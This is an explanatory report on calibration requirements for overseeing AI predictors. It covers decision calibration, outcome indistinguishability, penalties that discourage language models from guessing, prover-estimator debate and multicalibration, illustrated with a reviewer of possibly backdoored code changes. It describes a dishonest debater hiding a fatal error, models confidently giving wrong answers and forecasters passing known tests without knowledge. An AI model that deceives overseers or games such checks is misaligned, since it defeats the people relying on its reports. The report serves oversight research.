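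The experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of everyday images, used 40,000 images for the repair and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy rose by 0.30% and squared error fell by 0.0017. The gap between predicted and true loss still shrank, but less than with fewer categories, and the method was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration did far worse at that scale. In the skin-lesion tests, the decisions improved only slightly, so a hospital would gain mostly from knowing its losses in advance, which is half of what the theory offers. Because the tests used random loss functions, they don't measure how much that knowledge is worth for real treatments.

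### Losses that aren't linear, and checks that a sample can support

Two papers from 2025 extend the theory and show some of its limits. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers outcomes that are quantities, such as the hours of downtime a code change causes. A predicted average of one hour may mean one hour for certain or a 1% chance of 100 hours. A company that could survive one hour of downtime but not 100 has a loss that isn't linear in the outcome, so it can't decide what to do from the average alone.

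The standard remedy is to predict enough features of the outcome, such as the chance of exceeding each of several limits, to make the loss linear in those features. Some families of losses need a very large or even infinite number of features. Tang and colleagues prove that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, even checking decision calibration takes a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of features.

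The dependence on m disappears if she responds smoothly, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(−β × predicted loss). For the changes rated 0.24 in the earlier example, inspection had an expected loss of 0.5 and blocking 0.76. With β = 10, she would choose inspection about 93% of the time if these were her only options. A tiny change in the prediction then barely changes her behaviour, so the check has much less to cover, but she deliberately takes the worse action some of the time. The number of cases needed grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a version of the 2021 algorithm adapted to finite samples, so halving the tolerance ε takes 16 times as many cases instead of 64.

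In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) return to the single yes-or-no event and find a problem that rounding had hidden. If a reviewer can report any number between 0 and 1, every change can get a different number, and no finite sample is enough to estimate the expected calibration error. The same is true of the calibration decision loss, a measure closer to decisions, which is the most that anyone with any suitably scaled loss could gain by adjusting the predictions before acting on them.

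Whether calibrated decisions can be checked depends on which adjustments to the predictions count. Gopalan and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough if the adjustments never reverse the order of two predictions. Allowing all smooth adjustments makes the check impossible again, because even a smooth curve can wobble slightly above and below a threshold, and every crossing switches the action.

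For adjustments that preserve the order of the reports, the overseer can calculate an error for each interval of reports. She takes the difference between the sum of the reports in the interval and the number of flawed changes there, then divides it by the total number of changes across all intervals. If the outcome never alters an action's loss by more than one unit, no such adjustment can gain more per change than twice the largest interval error. For the reviewer that reports 0.10 and 0.38 where it should report 0.24, the largest interval error is 0.007, because its reports on 50 of 1,000 changes are off by 0.14 in the same direction. No order-preserving adjustment can therefore gain more than 0.014 units per change. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression, a common method that fits the best order-preserving correction, gives one predictor that does about as well as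 the best such correction for every loss. For yes-or-no events, then, an overseer can get most of what decision makers want from calibrated beliefs without certifying each probability.

### Language models and the outcomes of a task

A language model assigns probabilities to far too many strings of text to calibrate, and many of those strings mean the same thing. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) reduce the strings to the few outcomes that matter for a task. If a model is rating how harmful a text is, "Definitely a five" and a long explanation that ends in a five are the same outcome. They sample 20 responses to each question, count how often each outcome occurs, correct the resulting distribution using labelled examples, and output the answer with the lowest expected loss.

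Compared with choosing the lowest-loss answer from the uncorrected distribution, the method reduced the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B's average error in rating the similarity of two sentences from 1.18 to 0.67 points, and raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 78.5% to 88.3%. It also raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, from 51.1% to 60.6% in deciding whether to call a tool, ask for more information or abstain. It did not improve the Qwen model's score on TriviaQA questions, which stayed at 0.46.

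The corrections show that the raw probabilities were far from usable by an overseer. In one task, the model should have answered whenever its probability of being right exceeded 0.25, but the corrected model answered only when the raw probability was above about 0.7. In another task, which rated responses from 0 to 4, the corrected model never gave a 4 because its raw distribution did not distinguish the cases that deserved one.

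Tomov and colleagues also measured the extra loss that comes from acting on the uncorrected distribution. This extra loss strongly predicted how much the correction would help, while the expected calibration error was mostly unrelated to the improvement. That supports measuring errors by how much loss they add to decisions.

Their requirement lies between the two positions. They want the whole distribution calibrated, as a defender of calibrated beliefs would, but only over a handful of outcomes chosen for one task. Acting on the corrected distribution is then the best of all rules that use only the model's prediction, while decision calibration guarantees only that it is the best of the Bayes rules in the family. In practice this advantage was small. On the Qwen model, the 2021 algorithm had an error of 0.70 on sentence similarity, compared with 0.67 for their own method, and the two were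 within about 0.01 of each other on both question-answering tests. Both methods need new labelled examples and a new correction for each task.

### Answering only when sure enough

A language model could also meet a requirement on its decisions without reporting any probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a way to do this, starting from how people score these models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 5% sure should still guess.

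The proposal is to put a confidence target t in the question and tell the model the scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 50% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers only the first 60, it expects 54 right and 6 wrong, for a score of 54 − 18 = 36. If it answers everything, the other 40 questions add 20 points and subtract 60, so the score falls to −4. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the guesser would win by 74 to 54.

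A model is behaviourally calibrated if, for any stated target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and says "I don't know" when its chance is below. Overseers can test this by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different targets. They don't have to ask the model how confident it is, or group different phrasings of the same answer before calculating a probability.

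Zhao and colleagues found this family of losses, in which a person names an outcome or abstains, to be equivalent to confidence calibration. So if a model makes the right decision at every target, its choices reveal its confidence, as a code reviewer's choices do when the harm from a missed flaw varies.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses this connection to build a reward for stated confidence. A model that states a confidence c is treated as having answered at every target below c and abstained at every target above it. Its reward is the sum of its scores over all targets, with target t given a weight w(t). With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right expects 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p, so rewarding good decisions at all targets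 amounts to rewarding an honest statement of belief. The total differs from the negative of the Brier score only by a term that doesn't depend on c.

Existing models adapt only partly to stated targets. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later journal version of the proposal, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. All four abstained more often at higher targets. But when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

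The experiment also shows how a stated scoring rule changes developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, even though the model made fewer errors. With a one-point penalty for mistakes stated in the question, the same method raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55.

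Training a model to respond to the target has proved harder than stating the target in a prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on this prompt with targets drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model made fewer false statements during training, but its ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve at higher targets, so it had become more cautious in general without learning to adapt to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method intended to teach that adaptation directly.

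Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. Without one, the model has to estimate how serious an error would be, which the proposal doesn't test. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out partial answers, hedged guesses and the difference between small and dangerous mistakes.

### Guessing rates under one fixed loss

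Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge launched that October, scores every model with the same loss function. Its net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the rule above with t = 0.5. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

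This rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly, so it guesses on roughly 57% of the questions it can't answer correctly.

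A model can have a high hallucination rate and still get the best score available to it. A model that is 60% sure of every answer should answer every question under this loss, which would give it a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. So the rate alone doesn't show whether a model decides badly, and the net score shows it only for people who think a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. If a wrong answer lost 9 points and Claude Fable 5.2 behaved as it does now, it would score about −29.

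### What an average over cases leaves out

All these guarantees are about averages. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company can promise a hospital an accurate estimate of its total loss over its patients, but the hospital can't make the same promise to any one patient. An average guarantee may be enough for an overseer who handles thousands of code changes a day, but it is much less reassuring if one of the changes could do more damage than all the others together.

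As with calibrated beliefs, the guarantees cover only rules that use nothing but the prediction. Suppose that one coding agent wrote 20 of the 800 changes rated 0.02, and that 10 of those 20 are flawed. The other 780 contain 6 flaws, so the whole group still has 16, as the reviewer predicted. If each missed flaw adds 19 units to the overseer's loss, deploying the agent's changes adds 190 units, while blocking them would add 10. She could reduce her total loss of 420 units by 180 if she considered who wrote each change. The reviewer is still decision calibrated for her losses, because neither of her two rules uses the author's identity.

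Zhao and colleagues suggest extending the definition to losses that depend on the input. The extended definition would include multicalibration, which means calibration within every group in a specified collection. They expect this to be much harder for complex inputs such as medical images, and think it would require assumptions about how the loss can depend on the input.

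## The case for requiring predictions that named tests cannot refute

A reviewer can be decision calibrated and still give one coding agent's changes a 0.02 probability of being flawed when half of them are. The overseer would notice this if she checked that agent's changes separately. Dwork and colleagues base a requirement called outcome indistinguishability (OI) on checks like this.

### Real outcomes and simulated ones

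Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years after a treatment. The board receives old patient files, each with an outcome. The outcomes are either real or drawn from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted chance of 0.7 appears as a survivor with 70% probability. The program passes if the board can't tell which kind of outcomes it has.

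In the formal definition, x is a case, y is its real outcome and ŷ is an outcome drawn from the prediction p(x). A distinguisher A is a test that takes a case and an outcome, and perhaps some information about the predictor, and answers 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies OI with margin ε if, for every A in the named class,

|P[A(x, y; p) = 1] − P[A(x, ŷ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

To catch the error about the coding agent, the overseer could use a test that returns 1 when this agent wrote the change and the change is flawed, and 0 otherwise. The test returns 1 for ten of the 1,000 real records, a rate of 0.010. The reviewer gave each of the agent's 20 changes a 0.02 chance of being flawed, so in simulated records the test returns 1 an average of 0.4 times, a rate of 0.0004. The gap is 0.0096, so the reviewer would pass if the allowed margin were 0.01. An overseer who cares about small groups of changes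 therefore needs a much smaller margin.

A predictor passes a distinguisher's test if its predicted outcomes make the distinguisher output 1 as often as the real outcomes do. Too high a rate is as bad as too low a rate. Distinguishers can therefore test for properties that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as how differently two groups of patients fare.

OI doesn't require a program to predict the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test in the class can tell the two groups apart better than guessing. A program that gives every patient a 0.5 chance of survival then passes, although it is wrong about every patient. Likewise, the reviewer that reports 0.10 for every code change passes if none of the named tests can pick out the flawed ones.

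### Four levels of access

The class of tests also depends on how much of the predictor an auditor may see. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of queries each test may make, d is the length of a case's description, and c is a constant. A predictor's size is the number of logic gates needed to compute it.

| What the auditor sees | Matching requirement | Size of predictor that is enough |
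|---|---|---|
| Cases and outcomes | Multiaccuracy | about s/ε² |
| The predictions for those cases as well | Multicalibration | about s/ε² |
| Predictions for any other case she asks about | – | about s · q^(c/ε²) |
| The predictor's full code | – | about d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

Multiaccuracy means that the average prediction is right within every group in a named collection. Each group has a corresponding test that outputs 1 when a case belongs to the group and the event happens. The test's gap is the group's share of all cases multiplied by the error in its average prediction. The coding agent wrote 2% of the changes, and the reviewer's average prediction for them was off by 0.48, so the gap is 0.02 × 0.48 = 0.0096. Conversely, any test that uses only cases and outcomes defines two groups, the cases where it outputs 1 if the event happens and those where it outputs 1 if it doesn't. If the average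 predictions are right in both groups, the test can't distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

An average over a group can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the same agent also wrote 20 of the changes rated 0.60, of which only 2 are flawed. The reviewer now predicts 12.4 flaws among the agent's 40 changes, close to the actual 12. An auditor who sees only outcomes finds nothing wrong, but one who also sees the predictions can check each rating separately and find that 50% of the changes rated 0.02 are flawed and only 10% of those rated 0.60 are. Multicalibration rules out such errors by requiring calibration within every named group.

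With free queries, the auditor can ask about cases that aren't in the record. For example, she could pick out the changes whose rating rises when she deletes the author's comments, then test whether those changes are flawed more often than the reviewer predicts. With the code, she can do all of this and examine how the program computes its answers.

Dwork and colleagues prove that a passing predictor exists at every level, however complicated the real world is. Their method resembles the repair procedure for decision calibration. It finds a test that the predictor fails, shifts the predictions in the direction the test indicates, and repeats, stopping after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². But when each test can query the predictor q times, each new version must contain q copies of the previous one, so its size multiplies by q every round. If the margin ε is 0.1 and the constants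 are ignored, a predictor at the lower two levels is about 100 times as large as a test, while a predictor that must pass tests with just two queries each is 2¹⁰⁰ times as large.

At least some of this extra computation seems unavoidable. The argument relies on counting cliques, which are groups of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. The known methods become far slower as k grows. Dwork and colleagues construct a world whose outcomes encode the counts for groups of three, four, five and so on. Because the larger count breaks down into smaller ones, a fast test can check the predictor's answer about groups of five using its answers to several questions about groups of four. A set of fast tests can therefore force the predictor to do a very long calculation. If counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe, no fast predictor passes, and passing is about as hard as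 computing the true outcomes. A similar result holds under a milder assumption from complexity theory, but with a much smaller margin.

Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of the risk scores that courts use should at least be allowed to query the program that produces them. An auditor with limited computing power can run much stronger tests by querying the program than by examining only its past predictions. The same argument applies to a company that buys a code reviewer and receives only a log of its ratings.

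### Which tests, with how much access?

Each requirement in the earlier sections also corresponds to a class of tests. Tests for calibration use only the prediction and the outcome, and tests for decision calibration compute the loss from a decision. The strictest requirement is that the predictor give the true probability in every case. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that when the class contains every possible test of cases and outcomes, the largest gap equals the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

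The choice between calibrated beliefs and calibrated decisions is therefore a choice between two of many possible classes of tests. An overseer using outcome indistinguishability (OI) asks which errors she needs to catch and how much of the system her auditors can inspect. She might want calibration for each programming language and each author, accurate loss estimates for two decisions, and a few tests for backdoors. She can combine these requirements in one class without deciding whether they concern beliefs or decisions.

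Choosing tests also lets an overseer use limited data on the errors that matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions on the road. If it has a 1% error rate, its errors might all be missed leaves, or all be missed vehicles and pedestrians. If the class of tests is well chosen, they would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest test gap of 0.01 to one with 0.1 for both.

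Adding tests doesn't require much more data, because the original bound on the number of labelled cases grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. With a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, going from a thousand tests to a million raises the bound by about half. Halving the margin raises it at least 16-fold. Hu and colleagues replace the number of tests with a measure of how varied the tests are, which also covers infinite sets of tests.

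### Good decisions without a correct average

Treating losses as tests makes it possible to separate the two guarantees of decision calibration, good decisions and accurate forecasts of losses.

Omniprediction requires only that predictions lead to good decisions. An overseer names a family of losses and a comparison class of rules, such as "block every change longer than 500 lines". A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, acting on its predictions gives an average loss no higher than that of the best rule in the class, plus a small margin. The same predictor must meet this standard for every loss, even though the best rule can differ from one loss to another.

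Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, linked this idea to OI. They defined three conditions, each of which compares real outcomes y with simulated outcomes ŷ. Here ℓ is a loss, δ is its Bayes decision rule and c is a rule in the comparison class:

- Decision OI: the average of ℓ(y, δ(p(x))), the loss from acting on the prediction, hardly changes when ŷ replaces y.
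- Hypothesis OI: the average of ℓ(y, c(x)), the loss from following the comparison rule, hardly changes.
- Loss OI: the average of ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, δ(p(x))), the extra loss from following the comparison rule instead of the prediction, hardly changes.

Decision OI is the part of decision calibration that pairs each loss with its own decision rule. It gives the overseer an accurate forecast of her losses.

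Loss OI implies omniprediction. In the simulated world, the predictions are the true probabilities by construction, so the average loss from any other rule is at least as high as the loss from acting on them. Under loss OI, the difference between these average losses is nearly the same in the real world, so no comparison rule does much better there.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that omniprediction does not require any form of calibration, and that an omnipredictor can even have the wrong average prediction. It had been natural to suspect that calibration was required, since most known methods for building omnipredictors use some form of it.

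In their proof, Casacuberta and colleagues start with an omnipredictor and move some of its predictions towards the true probabilities. If an overseer acts when a prediction is above a threshold, moving it towards the true probability changes her action only if it crosses the threshold. The prediction is then on the same side as the true probability, so her new action is the better one. They show that this holds for every loss, not only those with two actions. Any predictor whose predictions all lie between those of an omnipredictor and the true probabilities is therefore an omnipredictor too. The predictions can move by different amounts in different cases, and the increases need not cancel out the decreases.

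Suppose the reviewer reports 0.10 for all 1,000 code changes, and no rule in the comparison class can tell the 100 flawed changes from the others. Acting on 0.10 is then as good as the best rule in the class. If we change the predictions for the 900 sound changes to 0 and leave the flawed ones at 0.10, every prediction is at least as close to the truth as before, so the reviewer is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is now 0.01, even though 10% of the changes are flawed.

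This reviewer could badly mislead an overseer who trusts its numbers. If she considers a missed flaw and a false alarm equally bad, she deploys everything, expects to miss 10 flaws and misses 100. The guarantee still holds, because no rule in her comparison class would have done better. If she considers a missed flaw 19 times as bad as a false alarm, she blocks exactly the 100 flawed changes. She expects to lose 90 units and loses none, while with the constant reviewer she would have lost 900.

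Casacuberta and colleagues give an example using strings of zeros and ones, where the event happens when the number of ones is odd. Rules that look at one digit don't help predict it, so a constant prediction of 1/2 is an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for every string with an odd number of ones gives another omnipredictor, with an average prediction of 3/4 for an event that happens half the time. More generally, they can build an omnipredictor whose average prediction is off by at least 1/4 whenever there is a yes-or-no outcome that rules in the comparison class can barely predict. That condition is mild when the set of cases is large and the rules are simple.

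### Predictable losses need more

Loss OI requires a form of calibration and a form of multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2023 that decision OI and hypothesis OI are together sufficient for loss OI. Decision OI is a weighted form of calibration, and hypothesis OI is multiaccuracy for groups derived from the losses and rules. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that both are also necessary, provided that some action, which they call neutral, has the same loss whatever happens.

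Sending a change to an engineer who catches every flaw is a neutral action, because its loss is half that of a false alarm whether or not the change is flawed. Suppose the comparison class includes the rule "inspect everything", and let α be the margin for loss outcome indistinguishability (OI). The proof has two steps.

1. Loss OI applied to this rule means that 0.5 minus the loss from acting on the predictions has nearly the same average for real and simulated outcomes. The 0.5 is the same in both worlds, so it cancels. The loss from acting on the predictions must therefore agree to within α, which is decision OI.
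2. The loss from any other comparison rule equals its extra loss plus the loss from acting on the predictions. Loss OI limits the change in the extra loss to α, and step 1 limits the change in the other part to α. The rule's own loss can therefore change by at most 2α, which is hypothesis OI.

If a loss has no neutral action, adding a suitable fixed amount to the loss for every flawed change creates one. This doesn't change which action is best, and the conclusion then applies to the adjusted loss.

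An overseer choosing among rules for blocking code may need only omniprediction. If she must decide whether to use the coding agent at all, she needs to know how many flaws will get through, and an omnipredictor's estimate of that number can be wrong by a factor of ten. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that omnipredictors are more plentiful than predictors that satisfy loss OI, so methods that aim for loss OI may do more than good decisions require.

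The extra work can be modest. Gopalan and colleagues studied calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration overall and correct averages within groups, but not calibration within each group. It guarantees loss OI for a family of standard losses that includes squared error. Their algorithm alternates between correcting the group averages and recalibrating, and each step lowers the squared error. This takes little more work than multiaccuracy alone. Full multicalibration takes more work and gives omniprediction for all convex losses that don't change too sharply, but it doesn't guarantee loss OI for all of them.

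### A debate with an estimator

OI also helps with questions whose answers people can't check directly. In an AI debate, two systems argue about a claim and break it into smaller claims until a person can judge one. Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) reports that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

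Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the opponent has to choose one to attack, it will usually choose a true claim and lose.

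Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent a different task. A prover makes the claims and an estimator only assigns probabilities to them. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then breaks the claim into smaller claims.
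3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of the smaller claims are true. The bet pays off according to what this distribution implies about the larger claim.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that claim and its probability.
5. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and this judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities in the final bet.

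In the prime-number example, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 0.1 chance of being false. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that it is true, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. Betting that the claim is false also averages zero. The estimator only needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, even if it can't find the false claim itself. This requirement is a version of OI with the prover as the tester.

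Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over the questions, a suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low without using vastly more computation than the prover. However, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per step, so each additional claim multiplies the bound by more than eight. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would need a different method to find one.

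An honest prover also needs its argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 12 studies support it, and 8 do. The majority is lost only if at least 2 of those 8 are overturned. If each has a probability ε of being overturned, this happens with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 12 files in a code change are free of backdoors has a ρ of 12, because an error about any one file reverses it.

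If an honest prover can answer every smaller claim and the argument is stable, the prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of breakdown. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and about 1/20,700 for ρ = 12. The smaller the payoff, the more debates it takes to train the prover to be honest. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct claim, but it still protects against false ones. The debate therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of partly redundant evidence than for claims that no single part of a program is harmful.

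The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The old definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one smaller claim is true given the answers to others. The new definition limits the error in each claim's own probability and allows those errors to be correlated in any way. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* had objected that the 2025 version's method for making arguments stable relied on independent pieces of evidence. The 2025 paper acknowledged that nobody could verify that independence.

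Experiments are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete trial of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Checking answers group by group

Multicalibration has given more encouraging results with language models. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predict whether a model's answer is correct, so that a provider can withhold the answer or add a warning. They had the open model Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it in a separate call whether each answer was right. They used the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" as the initial score.

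They corrected this score using two kinds of groups. Topic groups came from the wording of the questions, with 39 topics for the multiple-choice test MMLU. For the other groups, another model, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or treated several answers as plausible. The correction algorithm found the combination of group and score where the score was furthest from the observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases, and replaced the score there with that accuracy. It repeated this until the remaining errors were small.

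Grouping answers by reasoning revealed calibration errors that grouping by topic had missed. After correction by topic alone, 87 held-out answers about computer security scored between 70% and 80%. Their average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of them were correct, so the scores appeared well calibrated. But among answers whose reasoning had treated several options as plausible, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, though both sets had an average score of about 76%.

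The table gives the Brier score on held-out questions, where lower is better. "One correction" adjusts the scores without using any groups.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
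| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. On three of the benchmarks, the reasoning groups did almost as well without the topics. Fedorova and colleagues also found better detection of unsafe responses. They assume only that features of the written reasoning correlate with errors in the score, not that the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. The scores aren't used to train the model, so the method doesn't reward it for changing its reasoning.

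Adding a group can make the predictor less accurate. Fedorova and colleagues construct a small example in which an additional group leads the algorithm to merge cases it should have kept apart. The corrections also depend on labelled data similar to the cases where people will use them. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. A predictor fitted to PopQA with both kinds of groups had a Brier score of 0.269 on MMLU, worse than the uncorrected 0.233. This was the only one of 12 transfers between benchmarks in which the combined method did worse than no correction, and the combined method always transferred better than topics alone.

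### If nobody names the right test

The obvious objection to OI is that its guarantee is only as good as the named tests. Hu and colleagues give an extreme example in which the possible predictors differ on only half of the cases and every test ignores that half, so all of them pass perfectly. A company would have the same problem if it tested a code reviewer only on changes to documentation.

Stronger tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily expose hidden backdoors, because a predictor that always gives a probability of 0.10 passes whenever no test can find the backdoors from the code. An overseer who wants to know what information about backdoors a predictor's internal state contains needs tests that read its activations. She also needs true outcomes to test against, which she wouldn't have in the vault example.

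Dwork and colleagues warn that a wrong model can pass every efficient test, but they allow tests to be added later. Suppose investigators develop a new scanner that detects some backdoors. They can add its results to the description of each change, add tests that use those results, and resume correcting the old predictor. Every addition that exposes a substantial error brings the predictions closer to the truth, so only a limited number of additions can expose one. That is a good reason to keep extending the tests, but investigators still have to work out which scanner to build.

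Publishing the tests also carries a risk. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni about forecasters who make a series of predictions. For any test that a forecaster with the true probabilities would be likely to pass, there is a strategy at least as likely to pass whatever the weather does. A forecaster who knows the test in advance can therefore pass it without knowing anything about the weather.

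## Can the losses be named in advance?

Decision calibration protects an overseer only for the losses she has named. If she later weighs errors differently, or gives the reviewer to a team that does, even a reviewer that met the requirement perfectly can be worse than no reviewer.

### Reversed ratings

Suppose a reviewer gives 500 of 1,000 changes a 0.02 probability of being flawed and the other 500 a probability of 0.18, but the true rates are reversed, at 18% for the first group and 2% for the second. The overseer tests the reviewer when a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, so her threshold is 0.5 and she deploys every change. She expects to miss 10 + 90 = 100 flaws, and she misses 90 + 10 = 100.

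Later the company uses the same reviewer on payment software, where a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, the overseer deploys the changes rated 0.02 and blocks those rated 0.18. She expects 10 missed flaws and 410 false alarms, but gets 90 missed flaws and 490 false alarms.

| Cost of a missed flaw | Changes blocked | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Loss from blocking everything |
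|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 19 | 500 | 600 | 2,200 | 900 |

Even if she had deployed everything, she would have lost only 1,900 units. If she had known the ratings were reversed, she could have blocked the other group and lost 600.

The error harms only people whose thresholds lie between 0.02 and 0.18, who therefore consider a missed flaw about 4.6 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm. For everyone else, the reviewer's loss forecasts are exact. The overseer would have found the error if she had included one loss from that range in her original test. A calibration check would have found it without any list of losses, because both ratings are off by 0.16.

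A standard score can't stand in for the losses she doesn't know, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration*. In one of their examples, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.50. Suppose the event is a flaw, and a false alarm loses 1 unit while a missed flaw loses 9. Over 100 changes, following the forecaster leads to 10 false alarms and 10 missed flaws, for a loss of 100 units. Someone told only "0.50" would block every change and lose 50. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded score that rewards honest probabilities has a counterexample like this.

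### Covering every bounded loss at once

The overseer can avoid naming her losses by measuring the most that any decision maker could lose from trusting the reviewer's reports. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) starts with a single decision task and compares the payoff from trusting the reports with the payoff from acting on the true frequency behind each report. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such difference over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions the tasks allow.

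A simple formula gives the CDL to within a factor of two. For a threshold μ, find the groups whose report and true frequency lie on opposite sides of μ, and average the distances from μ to those true frequencies, counting every other group as zero. For the reversed ratings and any μ between 0.02 and 0.18, this gives

½(0.18 − μ) + ½(μ − 0.02) = 0.08.

The CDL lies between the largest such value and twice that value, so here it is between 0.08 and 0.16. The overseer's loss falls in this range. She lost 1,600 units more than necessary on 1,000 changes, or 1.6 per change, which is 0.084 after dividing by 19 to make her worst loss equal to 1.

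Only a perfectly calibrated reviewer has a CDL of zero, so perfect protection for every loss again requires calibrated beliefs. The two requirements differ when errors are small and scattered. Suppose a reviewer spreads 10,000 changes evenly over 100 ratings, and each rating is off by 0.10, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. If false alarms and missed flaws are equally bad, an error matters only when the threshold of 0.5 falls between the rating and the true rate. That can happen for about 20 of the ratings, so the average loss is at most about 0.04. Other thresholds also affect only a few ratings each. Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is always between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

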